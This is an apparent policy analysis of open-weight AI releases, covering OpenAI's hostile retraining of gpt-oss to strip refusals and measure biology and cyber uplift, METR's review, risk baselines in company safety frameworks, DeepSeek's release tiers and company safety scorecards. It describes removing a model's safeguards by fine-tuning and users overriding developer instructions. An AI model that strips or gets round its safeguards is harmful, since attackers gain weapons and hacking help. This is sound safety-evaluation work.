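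The researchers easily reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and compared it with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals so that refusals wouldn't affect the comparison of abilities.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss |
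|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| Finding faults in published lab procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding faults in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The retrained model knew a lot but was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, which matters to anyone trying to make a weapon in a laboratory. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model.

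The study also cast doubt on one of gpt-oss's protections. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This doesn't contradict the more hopeful research on excluding harmful topics from training data, since halving a dataset is much milder than removing it.

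Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and that no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

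OpenAI also ran its biology tests on three open models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the biological help already available. The researchers did not retrain the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the tests were under way, so gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier.

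OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity even after hostile retraining. OpenAI then published the weights.

The study was a serious attempt to find the worst case, but it could still have missed it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model fairly simple tools and did not try adding back the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also keep the weights and use better methods later. The cyber results in particular date from 2025, and by 2026 testers had seen an open model, GLM-5.3, complete some long, multi-stage attacks.

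OpenAI also ran its ordinary safety tests on gpt-oss and published some unflattering results. The open models refused forbidden requests about as reliably as o4-mini but were worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, gpt-oss-120b followed the developer's instructions 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%. That weakness matters more in an open model, because a company that builds a product on it doesn't have OpenAI's filters as a second defence.

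### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its retraining method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on finding faults in lab procedures and wrote a new test on procedures that had never appeared online.

METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six of its urgent points. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table lists eight.

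METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had never published what would count as High. That made one biology test, on faults in published lab procedures, unusually important. The closed o3 had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests but still scored below it on this one. METR therefore asked for extra checks on the test, training data closer to it, and clear criteria for how its results would affect the decision.

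OpenAI made the checks and added the data, but it did not publish criteria. It said it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds set in advance. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

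This is a serious gap, because the release depended on the conclusion that the model was "below High". A company that wants to publish a model has an incentive to set the threshold just above the model's score. Setting the threshold before testing prevents this, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened unless they also see the threshold beforehand. METR suggested publishing thresholds in advance or, as a compromise, regularly sharing updated ones with the public or outside reviewers before any test that uses them.

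METR also raised a risk that OpenAI had left out of its study. A biotechnology start-up with far more money than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish its own version, which someone else could then develop further. An open model can gain abilities this way as several groups retrain it in turn, but the original developer tests only for what one attacker might add.

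METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version, but it did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI let outsiders examine the method and published a list of the urgent suggestions it had rejected, which is more than most developers have done for an open release.

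OpenAI does not seem to have released a comparable general-purpose open model since gpt-oss. Its release page for late September to early November 2026 lists GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator, among others, but no open-weight model. The gpt-oss study is therefore still a single case, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would run the same test on a stronger open model or hold that model back if it failed.

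### Open and closed models at Google, xAI, Alibaba and Nvidia

Google justified testing its open models less by arguing, in its March 2025 report on Gemma 3, that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about weaker ones. It therefore ran a shorter set of tests on Gemma 3, measuring how often the model broke Google's content policies and how much it knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Google judged that the model knew little about these hazards. It tested its closed Gemini 2.5 Pro much more widely, including for cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour, and reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyber abilities. Google did not report any tests in which it retrained Gemma 3 to behave harmfully, as an attacker might.

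The gpt-oss results give Google's argument some support, because the retrained model still trailed the stronger o3 on most tests. But it beat o3 on one, so testing the closed model is enough only if that model is fairly far ahead of the open one. The test must also measure what the closed model can do without its safeguards, because a good result that depends on Gemini's filters isn't evidence about Gemma.

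xAI treated its models even more unequally. In August 2025 it published a report on the closed Grok 4 with results on weapons knowledge, hacking and refusals. Days later it released the weights of Grok 2.5 with instructions for running the model and a licence, but no safety results. Grok 2.5 was about a year old and well behind the best models, so the danger was probably small. A short test could have confirmed that, and xAI already had the questions.

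Alibaba comes closest to treating its open and closed models equally, because it published little about severe risks for either. It described the training and benchmark scores of its open Qwen3 models in detail and released benchmark scores when it launched the closed Qwen3-Max, but it reported no tests of whether any of these models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The public may have learned more about Qwen3's biological abilities from OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss than from Alibaba.

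Nvidia has no well-known closed model to compare with its open Nemotron models. The company defines a frontier model so narrowly that even a very capable Nemotron could be exempt from the extra steps in its framework.

### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. Under its 2025 safety framework, written when Llama was still its main model family, Meta would not release a model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the danger. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signalled a change when he wrote that the company would need to be careful about which models it opened.

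In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. According to Fortune (2026), few people could use the model outside Meta's own products at first.

Meta published more about the safety of its closed Muse Spark family than most developers publish about any open model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and explains how Meta decided to launch and how it protects the weights. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on the next version, is more than 110 pages long.

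The framework Meta used for the April launch requires it to update its safety report when a closed model becomes open. This is sensible because opening a model changes the risk even if the weights stay the same. The update should include something like OpenAI's retraining test, because Meta's usual tests of models without safety measures show roughly what an attacker could get by removing refusals, but not what extra training could add.

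Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta distilled them from the larger, closed Muse Spark, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026). Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

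Meta kept that promise in October, when it published Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, but the model was no longer its best. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 by 2 September and would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It had also introduced the stronger, closed Muse Wonder before the October release.

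According to PyTorch, Meta released the weights with software support for two common kinds of further training. Most people will use that software to adapt the model to their own work. But the attacker OpenAI imagined needed good training software, and Meta has made some of it easier to get. Muse Spark Open's size is still an obstacle, since retraining a model with 816 billion parameters takes far more hardware than running it.

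Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, according to Fortune. A safety test could be just as misleading if the tested version differs from the published one, so this is also a reason to check which version Meta tests. OpenAI disclosed that it ran its retraining study on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and said it believed the final model had similar abilities.

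### Is opening only weaker models a safety rule or a commercial choice?

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have all published weights for weaker models while keeping their best ones closed. Safety concerns could explain this, because stronger models are more dangerous, but so could commercial interest, because giving away its best model would undercut a company's sales. Habibi finds that developers are less likely to openly release a model with a large lead over existing open ones, which fits both explanations.

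OpenAI has the better case for calling its practice a safety rule. When it released gpt-oss, it was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and it ran a test that could have kept gpt-oss closed too. The gap in ability between its open and closed models has since grown. In September 2026, OpenAI's closed Astra model became the first that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, and those safeguards would be useless once the weights were public.

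Meta's decisions seem to have been driven more by business. If Muse Spark was too dangerous to open in April, the presumably stronger version that Meta opened in October should have been more dangerous still. Meta might have finished new tests in between, or decided that the danger mattered less after other capable open models appeared. But its business reasons had also changed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* points to the rising cost of running AI models and companies' wish for more control over the models they use. Nolan adds that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave Meta a way to stand out and a political argument for government support.

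Safety may still have played a part. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited both security and performance when Meta opened Muse Spark and kept Muse Wonder closed. Outsiders can't easily separate the two reasons, and Wang may well have meant both.

Even a sincere rule of opening only weaker models would be a poor safety rule if "weaker" meant weaker than the company's own best model, because the limit would rise whenever that model improved. Suppose a company always opened models one year behind its flagship, and its flagship reached Astra's level in September 2026. Anyone could download a model that capable in September 2027. The delay would give defenders a year to fix their systems, which is valuable if they use it, but the dangerous ability would still be released. A good safety rule would name an ability that the company will not release in open weights, however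 far ahead its closed models are.

The clearest evidence that a company takes these tests seriously would be cancelling a promised open release because the model failed a test of whether it could be retrained for harmful uses. If rivals were winning customers with their own open models at the time, commercial motives could hardly explain the decision. OpenAI's delay in July 2025 is a mild example, since it lasted only weeks and OpenAI then released the model. There is no well-known case of a large company abandoning an open release for this reason.

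Meta could settle much of the question about its own models by retraining both Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder as an attacker would, then publishing how the results compare with thresholds it had set beforehand. If only Muse Wonder crossed a threshold, Meta would have a good safety reason for keeping it closed. If neither did, Meta's reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed would probably be commercial. If both did, Meta should not have released Muse Spark Open.

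## Do available open models lower the safety bar for closed ones?

Available open models can lower the safety bar for closed ones at Microsoft and Amazon, which measure some dangers against the tools people already have. As open models improve, a closed model has to do more before these companies count it as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each measured at least one weapons danger against a fixed baseline instead, but all three have clauses that let them consider rivals' models when deciding which safeguards are enough. There is no public record of a company relaxing its safeguards under such a clause.

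### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the harm it could cause, regardless of what other tools are available. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In a hypothetical trial, 5 out of 100 beginners complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with internet search alone, 30 with the best open model, and 34 with a new closed model. The closed model adds 29 successes compared with internet search, but only 4 compared with the open model. A company that used only the comparison with the open model could call its own model nearly harmless, even though about a third of beginners succeed with it.

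29 is also a marginal figure, but a baseline of internet search alone doesn't change when someone publishes a better open model, so a rule based on it works much like an absolute one.

### Baselines that move

After testing a model, Microsoft may consider how much more help it gives than current tools, "including currently available open-weights models". This comparison can affect the model's risk grade, so a model whose test results fit the "high" description could be graded "medium" because an open model gives similar help. It would then avoid further review before release. Microsoft gives no formula for the comparison, so its effect on the grade could be large or very small.

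A later step could have the opposite effect. Before release, Microsoft's staff must argue to executives that the model's "marginal benefits" outweigh "any residual risk". An open model that already helps attackers probably gives honest users many of the same benefits as the closed one. Read literally, this step counts only the benefits that go beyond the open model's, but all of the closed model's residual risk.

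Amazon counts a model as crossing its weapons or cyberattack threshold only if the model gives material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". A model that merely matches a public one therefore doesn't trigger Amazon's duty to add safeguards. The threshold for automating AI research has no such wording, so other companies' progress does not affect it.

One of Amazon's methods is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. In the invented trial, the result would be 29 if the second group couldn't use the open model and 4 if it could. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search, so the company may have had a weaker baseline in mind, but an open-weight model is also a publicly available tool on any ordinary reading.

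Meta used to have an even looser test. It asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the answer was no if a comparable model existed elsewhere. In its April 2026 framework, which it has since replaced, Meta asked whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat. Two equally capable models can both do that, so a rival's release was no longer enough to make the answer no. Meta still considered test results and incidents from comparable models when it assessed the risk remaining after safeguards.

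### Fixed baselines, and clauses on rivals' releases

OpenAI judges how much a model helps novices create biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore reach the High level even if every rival's model gives the same help. Other companies' models matter later, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the risk from rival models that have crossed the same thresholds and how well their developers protect them.

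In April 2025, OpenAI also added a clause on rivals' releases, which it summarised in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
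- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety", and it is a real limit if the rival is a closed lab with good filters. It is much weaker if the rival has published its weights, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and almost any filter would be more protective. The first condition would then be the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

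The clause applies only to releases by "another" developer, so OpenAI cannot cite its own gpt-oss as a reason to relax its safety commitments. Microsoft's and Amazon's commitments have no such exclusion, so their own open models could count among the available tools.

Google has also separated measuring harm from judging safeguards. In version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, Google measured extra harm from weapons against a "baseline without generative AI", which open models cannot raise. But in the 2026 version, Google may take rivals' weaker safeguards into account when it judges its own.

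Anthropic changed its approach most openly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that approach in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

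Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that the risk it adds is small, even when it thinks the absolute risk from the industry is high. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its own contribution is small. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the argument as excusing such risks by pointing to competitors that are worse.

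Competitors can also raise Anthropic's safety bar. If Anthropic clearly leads in building a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it promises to match or exceed them. But the promise to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

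| Company and version | Baseline for judging danger | How other companies' models can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Current tools, including open-weight models | They can affect the model's grade |
| Amazon | Other public research and tools, for weapons and cyberattacks | They can keep a model below the threshold |
| Meta, April 2026 | None named | They inform the review of remaining risk |
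| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for biology | OpenAI may relax safeguards on three conditions |
| Google | A world without generative AI, for weapons (version 3.0) | Google may consider similar models with weaker safeguards (2026) |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | They can help to justify going ahead, with disclosure |

### How five models can avoid review

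When a company judges its closed models against the best open model, dangerous abilities can grow a long way without triggering a review. For example, a hypothetical company reviews a closed model only if it scores at least 10 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous abilities. If each new closed model is 8 points ahead, and open models catch up before the next one arrives, scores rise by 8 points with each release without triggering a review.

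| Round | Best open model | New closed model | Gain over the best open model | Gain over the first open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 58 | 66 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 66 | 74 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 74 | 82 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 82 | 90 | 8 | 40 |

After five rounds the closed model scores 90, and the company has not reviewed any of the five models. An absolute threshold of 70 would have triggered a review of the third model, which scores 74. A 10-point trigger measured from the original open model would have triggered a review of the second, which scores 66. Tying a threshold to a past year, as OpenAI does with 2021, has the same advantage because the baseline stays fixed.

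A company that publishes open weights can affect whether its own closed model needs a review. Suppose the best open model from any other developer scores 55 in the second round. The company's new closed model, at 66, would be 11 points ahead and need a review. But if the company has published the weights of its own 58-point model, the lead is only 8 points and there is no review.

Hosting has a subtler effect, because a cloud company that runs a large open model as a service makes it available to people without the hardware for it. The company can then truthfully describe that model as an available tool when it judges a closed model of its own. Amazon can do this with the open models on Bedrock, including its own Ergo. Nothing suggests that Amazon or any other company publishes or hosts models for this purpose, and the baseline of available tools would rise without any single company's help.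 But a company that backs both kinds of model has some influence over the standard it applies to itself.

Closed models can also raise the baseline. Meta's open Muse Glimmer, for example, was distilled from the closed Muse Spark. If a closed release helps open models catch up, part of the risk those models add is also due to the closed model, which a comparison on release day leaves out. The baseline is unlikely to fall again, because nobody can recall published weights.

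### When is marginal reasoning sound?

If attackers already have an equally useful open model, holding back a closed one does little to stop them and deprives honest users of a product. Anthropic made this argument to defend Fable 5 after Amazon's report, which was reasonable because Anthropic had tried other models, including an open-weight one, on the same tasks.

A similar overall score is much weaker evidence, because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. In the last round of the example, the open model scores 82 and the closed one 90. If those scores are each model's percent chance of getting a step right, and a project takes ten steps with no retries, the open model succeeds about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰) and the closed one about 35% (0.90¹⁰). The closed model is then about two and a half times as likely to complete the project, even though the 8-point gap was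 too small to trigger a review. The difference would be smaller for attackers who can check their work and try again.

Whether an open or closed model is easier to use can depend on the attacker's skill. A beginner will find it far easier to open a closed model's chatbot than to set up an open model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Skilled attackers may find the open model the easier choice, since the open models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests rarely refused and GLM-5.2 was cheaper to run than comparable Claude models. A company should therefore compare the models for each kind of attacker it worries about.

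Even if two models are equally capable, the number of people who would misuse each one matters. Suppose 100 people with bad intentions would take the trouble to set up an open model, but 1,000 would ask a chatbot they already use. Removing the chatbot's safeguards could then give the same help to ten times as many people. These figures are also invented, but a company with a popular product would need real ones before it could conclude that its safeguards no longer matter.

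A closed model with good filters and monitoring may add little risk even if it is somewhat more capable than the best open one. This can be a good reason to release the model with its safeguards, but it doesn't justify removing them. Without the safeguards, attackers would have a second unguarded model, and the developer would lose its chance to spot them, ban them and learn what they were trying to do.

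The hardest problem for marginal reasoning is that each small step can look acceptable. In the five-round example, every new model adds only 8 points, and no decision takes the total of 40 into account. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone is still serious, because the others may not stop if one company does. But a company can admit that a model has crossed an absolute threshold and then argue separately that holding it back would achieve little. Outsiders can at least see and challenge that argument. If the threshold itself includes a comparison with what is already available, as Amazon's does, the company may have no crossing to report.

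Thinking Machines Lab, which develops open-weight models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that a safe release depends on both the model and how ready the world is for it. The company favours staged releases and support for defenders. On this view, whether a dangerous ability is already available matters less than whether defenders have had time to prepare for it.

### DeepSeek's combination of tests

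DeepSeek published the clearest rule based on open models on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek compares each model with others separately in each area (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*), so a dangerous strength in one area is visible even when the model's overall ranking is modest. When DeepSeek plans to open a model, it also tests that model without the filters that protect its online service.

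刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights once it passes the relevant safety tests.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. DeepSeek also checks it against a "red line" for risk and applies strict safeguards, and an ethics committee must approve any release of the weights.
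- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if tests show that the remaining risk is well below the red line. The committee must approve this too.

This rule would have covered all five closed models in the example, because each one beat the best open model and DeepSeek does not require a 10-point lead. Its weakness is that the upper limit of the lowest tier, L1, still rises as open models improve. After open models reach 82, a new model scoring 81 would be L1, although the same score would have put it far ahead of every open model at the start. Much then depends on how strict the ordinary safety tests are. DeepSeek's own releases could also raise the line between L1 and L2 for its later models.

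### Has a company used one of these clauses?

There is no documented case of a company lowering its safeguards under a clause on marginal risk or rivals' releases. OpenAI would have to announce such a change, and no announcement has appeared, even though it has applied its framework to a very capable model, Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes no comparison with other tools, so progress in open models could not have kept Astra below it. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

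Silence from Microsoft and Amazon is less informative. Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk grade and relevant test results, but not how much the comparison with open models affected the grade, so outsiders might never learn that a model graded "medium" would have been graded "high" without it. Amazon promises to publish information about its evaluations when it launches a frontier model, but does not specifically promise to say which tools it used as the baseline.

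OpenAI did judge gpt-oss partly against other open models, but it didn't need the clause because it also found that the model was below its High threshold. Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a closer case, because the company gave up a promise to act alone partly in anticipation of what competitors might do. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic backs only closed models, so a company can loosen its promises because of its rivals without backing both open and closed ones.

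## Do companies with mixed portfolios keep their promises better or worse?

Published scores do not show that companies with mixed portfolios keep their promises better or worse than others. Four studies have each scored at least nine AI companies by a single method, and the ranking changes from one study to the next. On average, mixed companies come first in one study and last in another. They also differ greatly from each other. OpenAI and Mistral are both mixed, and in July 2026 one had the second-best safety score of nine companies and the other had the worst.

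### Who published a safety framework?

The easiest promise to check is the one companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve companies that had done so and listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Inflection sold only closed models, Mistral had both kinds, and Z.ai mainly published open ones. Of the six large mixed companies that had signed (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI), only Mistral had not published a framework.

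A company can publish a safety framework and still not follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without them and did not publish a report until August. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework.

### How the four studies scored companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked at the widest range of conduct. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June and graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. No company scored above a C+.

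Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise far more by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

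The most direct comparison of promises with conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting the models' limitations. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers answered each question separately, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with colleagues. The companies scored 53% on average. A "no" means only that the researchers found no adequate public proof, so a company could keep a promise privately and still lose the point.

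Outsiders can check few promises unless companies are transparent, though transparency is not the same as safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about what they disclose, including training data, risk tests and rules for users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

### How the groups compare

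The table groups companies by their position when the researchers gathered their evidence. A company counts as mixed if it had a substantial business in both open and closed models, whether it trained or hosted them. OpenAI therefore counts as closed before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Meta as mainly open before it launched the closed Muse Spark in April 2026.

| What the study scored | Closed only | Mixed | Mainly open |
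|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Anthropic 2.66 | OpenAI 2.28, Google 2.01, Meta 1.32, Alibaba 0.87, xAI 0.65, Mistral 0.33; average 1.24 | Z.ai 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47; average 0.68 |
| Safety frameworks, 2025 (%) | Anthropic 34, Magic 11; average 22.5 | OpenAI 33, Google 20, Amazon 18, Microsoft 18, xAI 16; average 21 | Meta 21, Nvidia 16; average 18.5 |
| White House commitments, end of 2024 (%) | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Adobe 37, Inflection 37; average 59 | Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67; average 72 | Meta 67, IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Stability AI 37; average 52 |
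| Transparency, 2025 (out of 100) | Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, Midjourney 14; average 32 | Google 41, Amazon 39, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14; average 28 | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31; average 56 |

Anthropic leads the first two rows, but it is the only closed company of the nine in the first row. Even if a company's mix had no effect on its grade, Anthropic would have a one-in-nine chance of coming first there. Other closed companies did badly. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, scored 11% for its framework, and Midjourney, which makes image generators, tied for last on transparency.

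The averages for mixed companies combine very different scores. In the July index, OpenAI scored almost seven times as much as Mistral and was much closer to Anthropic than to the average mixed company. OpenAI's framework scored one percentage point less than Anthropic's, while those of the other four mixed companies scored between 16% and 20%. The mixed companies' scores were close together only on the White House commitments, and that row includes just three of them.

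Small changes to the groups also change the results. The table leaves out several companies that are hard to classify, including Writer, which sells AI to businesses, has a closed flagship model and scored 72 for transparency. Counting Writer as closed would raise the closed average from 32 to 42, while counting it as mixed would raise the mixed average from 28 to 35, above the closed group's 32. In the framework study, counting Cohere, G42 and Naver as mixed would lower the mixed average from 21% to 18%.

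One result counts against the mixed companies. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their flagship models for risks before release and published the results at release. None of the four was mixed when the researchers chose the models. Timing may partly explain this, since Google did report risk tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI also kept publishing such tests after it became mixed.

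### Criteria that favour closed or open models

Some of the scoring rules put open models at a disadvantage. Three of the 30 White House questions are about protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of those three points, while Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI earned none. The commitment covers unreleased weights, so a developer of open models still has weights to protect before release. But the study looked at each company's flagship model, and Meta's was Llama 3.3, which anyone could download.

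Wang and colleagues scored another commitment more leniently. Four questions cover whether a company marks AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them. Anthropic received all four points because it generates neither images nor audio. Wang and colleagues gave developers no similar allowance for having published their weights.

Removing the three questions about weights narrows the gap between mixed and mainly open companies by less than three percentage points. The mixed average rises from 72% to 75%, and the mainly open average from 52% to 57%.

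The other safety studies have similar criteria. One indicator in the July index is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is very hard for a company that has published its weights. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for filters, monitoring of use and security against theft. A low score on these points can be fair, because people who misuse an open model face fewer barriers. But the score reflects the decision to publish the weights, and a company can do that without breaking any promise.

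The transparency index has the opposite bias. It awards a point for open weights and others for disclosing details of a model's design, many of which people can work out from the weights anyway. On basic information about the model, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored 75%, while Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero. But openness did not guarantee a good overall score. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models were far more influential, averaged 30.

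### None of the studies scores hosting

None of the four studies scores companies on the models they host. The July index leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft and Nvidia also declined to take part in the transparency index. One company that declined, which Wan and colleagues do not name, said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

Where the studies do include a cloud company, they score it on one of its own models. Wang and colleagues judged Microsoft on Phi-4, a small open-weight model. Microsoft and the other first signatories had limited the commitments to models more powerful than the industry's best in mid-2023, so the commitments may not have applied to Phi-4. Amazon's transparency score is based on Nova Premier, which the company has since wound down, and does not cover other developers' models on Bedrock.

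A company may get no credit at all for testing another company's model. Scale AI, which sells testing services, checks other developers' models before release. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but gave Scale no point for internal testing, because they found no such tests of its own models. By the same rule, the weeks Microsoft spent testing Grok 4 would not have affected its score.

Amazon and Microsoft each scored 18% in the framework study, although Microsoft had worded its 2025 framework more broadly than Amazon had. The study gives no separate score for which models a framework covers.

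### Did scores change when companies changed their mix?

Meta offers the clearest comparison over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published when Llama was still Meta's main model family, the company scored 1.10 and came sixth of eight. In the July 2026 edition, three months after it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, it scored 1.32 and came fourth. Of the companies graded in both editions, only Meta's score rose. Its grade for safety frameworks went from D+ to C-, and its grade for sharing information from D- to D+.

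Meta also published long safety reports on the Muse Spark models, so the move to closed models coincided with more disclosure. But Meta had also rewritten its framework, and it answered the institute's survey, which it had not done for the December edition. California had begun to require large developers to publish frameworks. The institute had changed some of its experts and added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The index's evidence ended two months before Meta returned to open weights, so it cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

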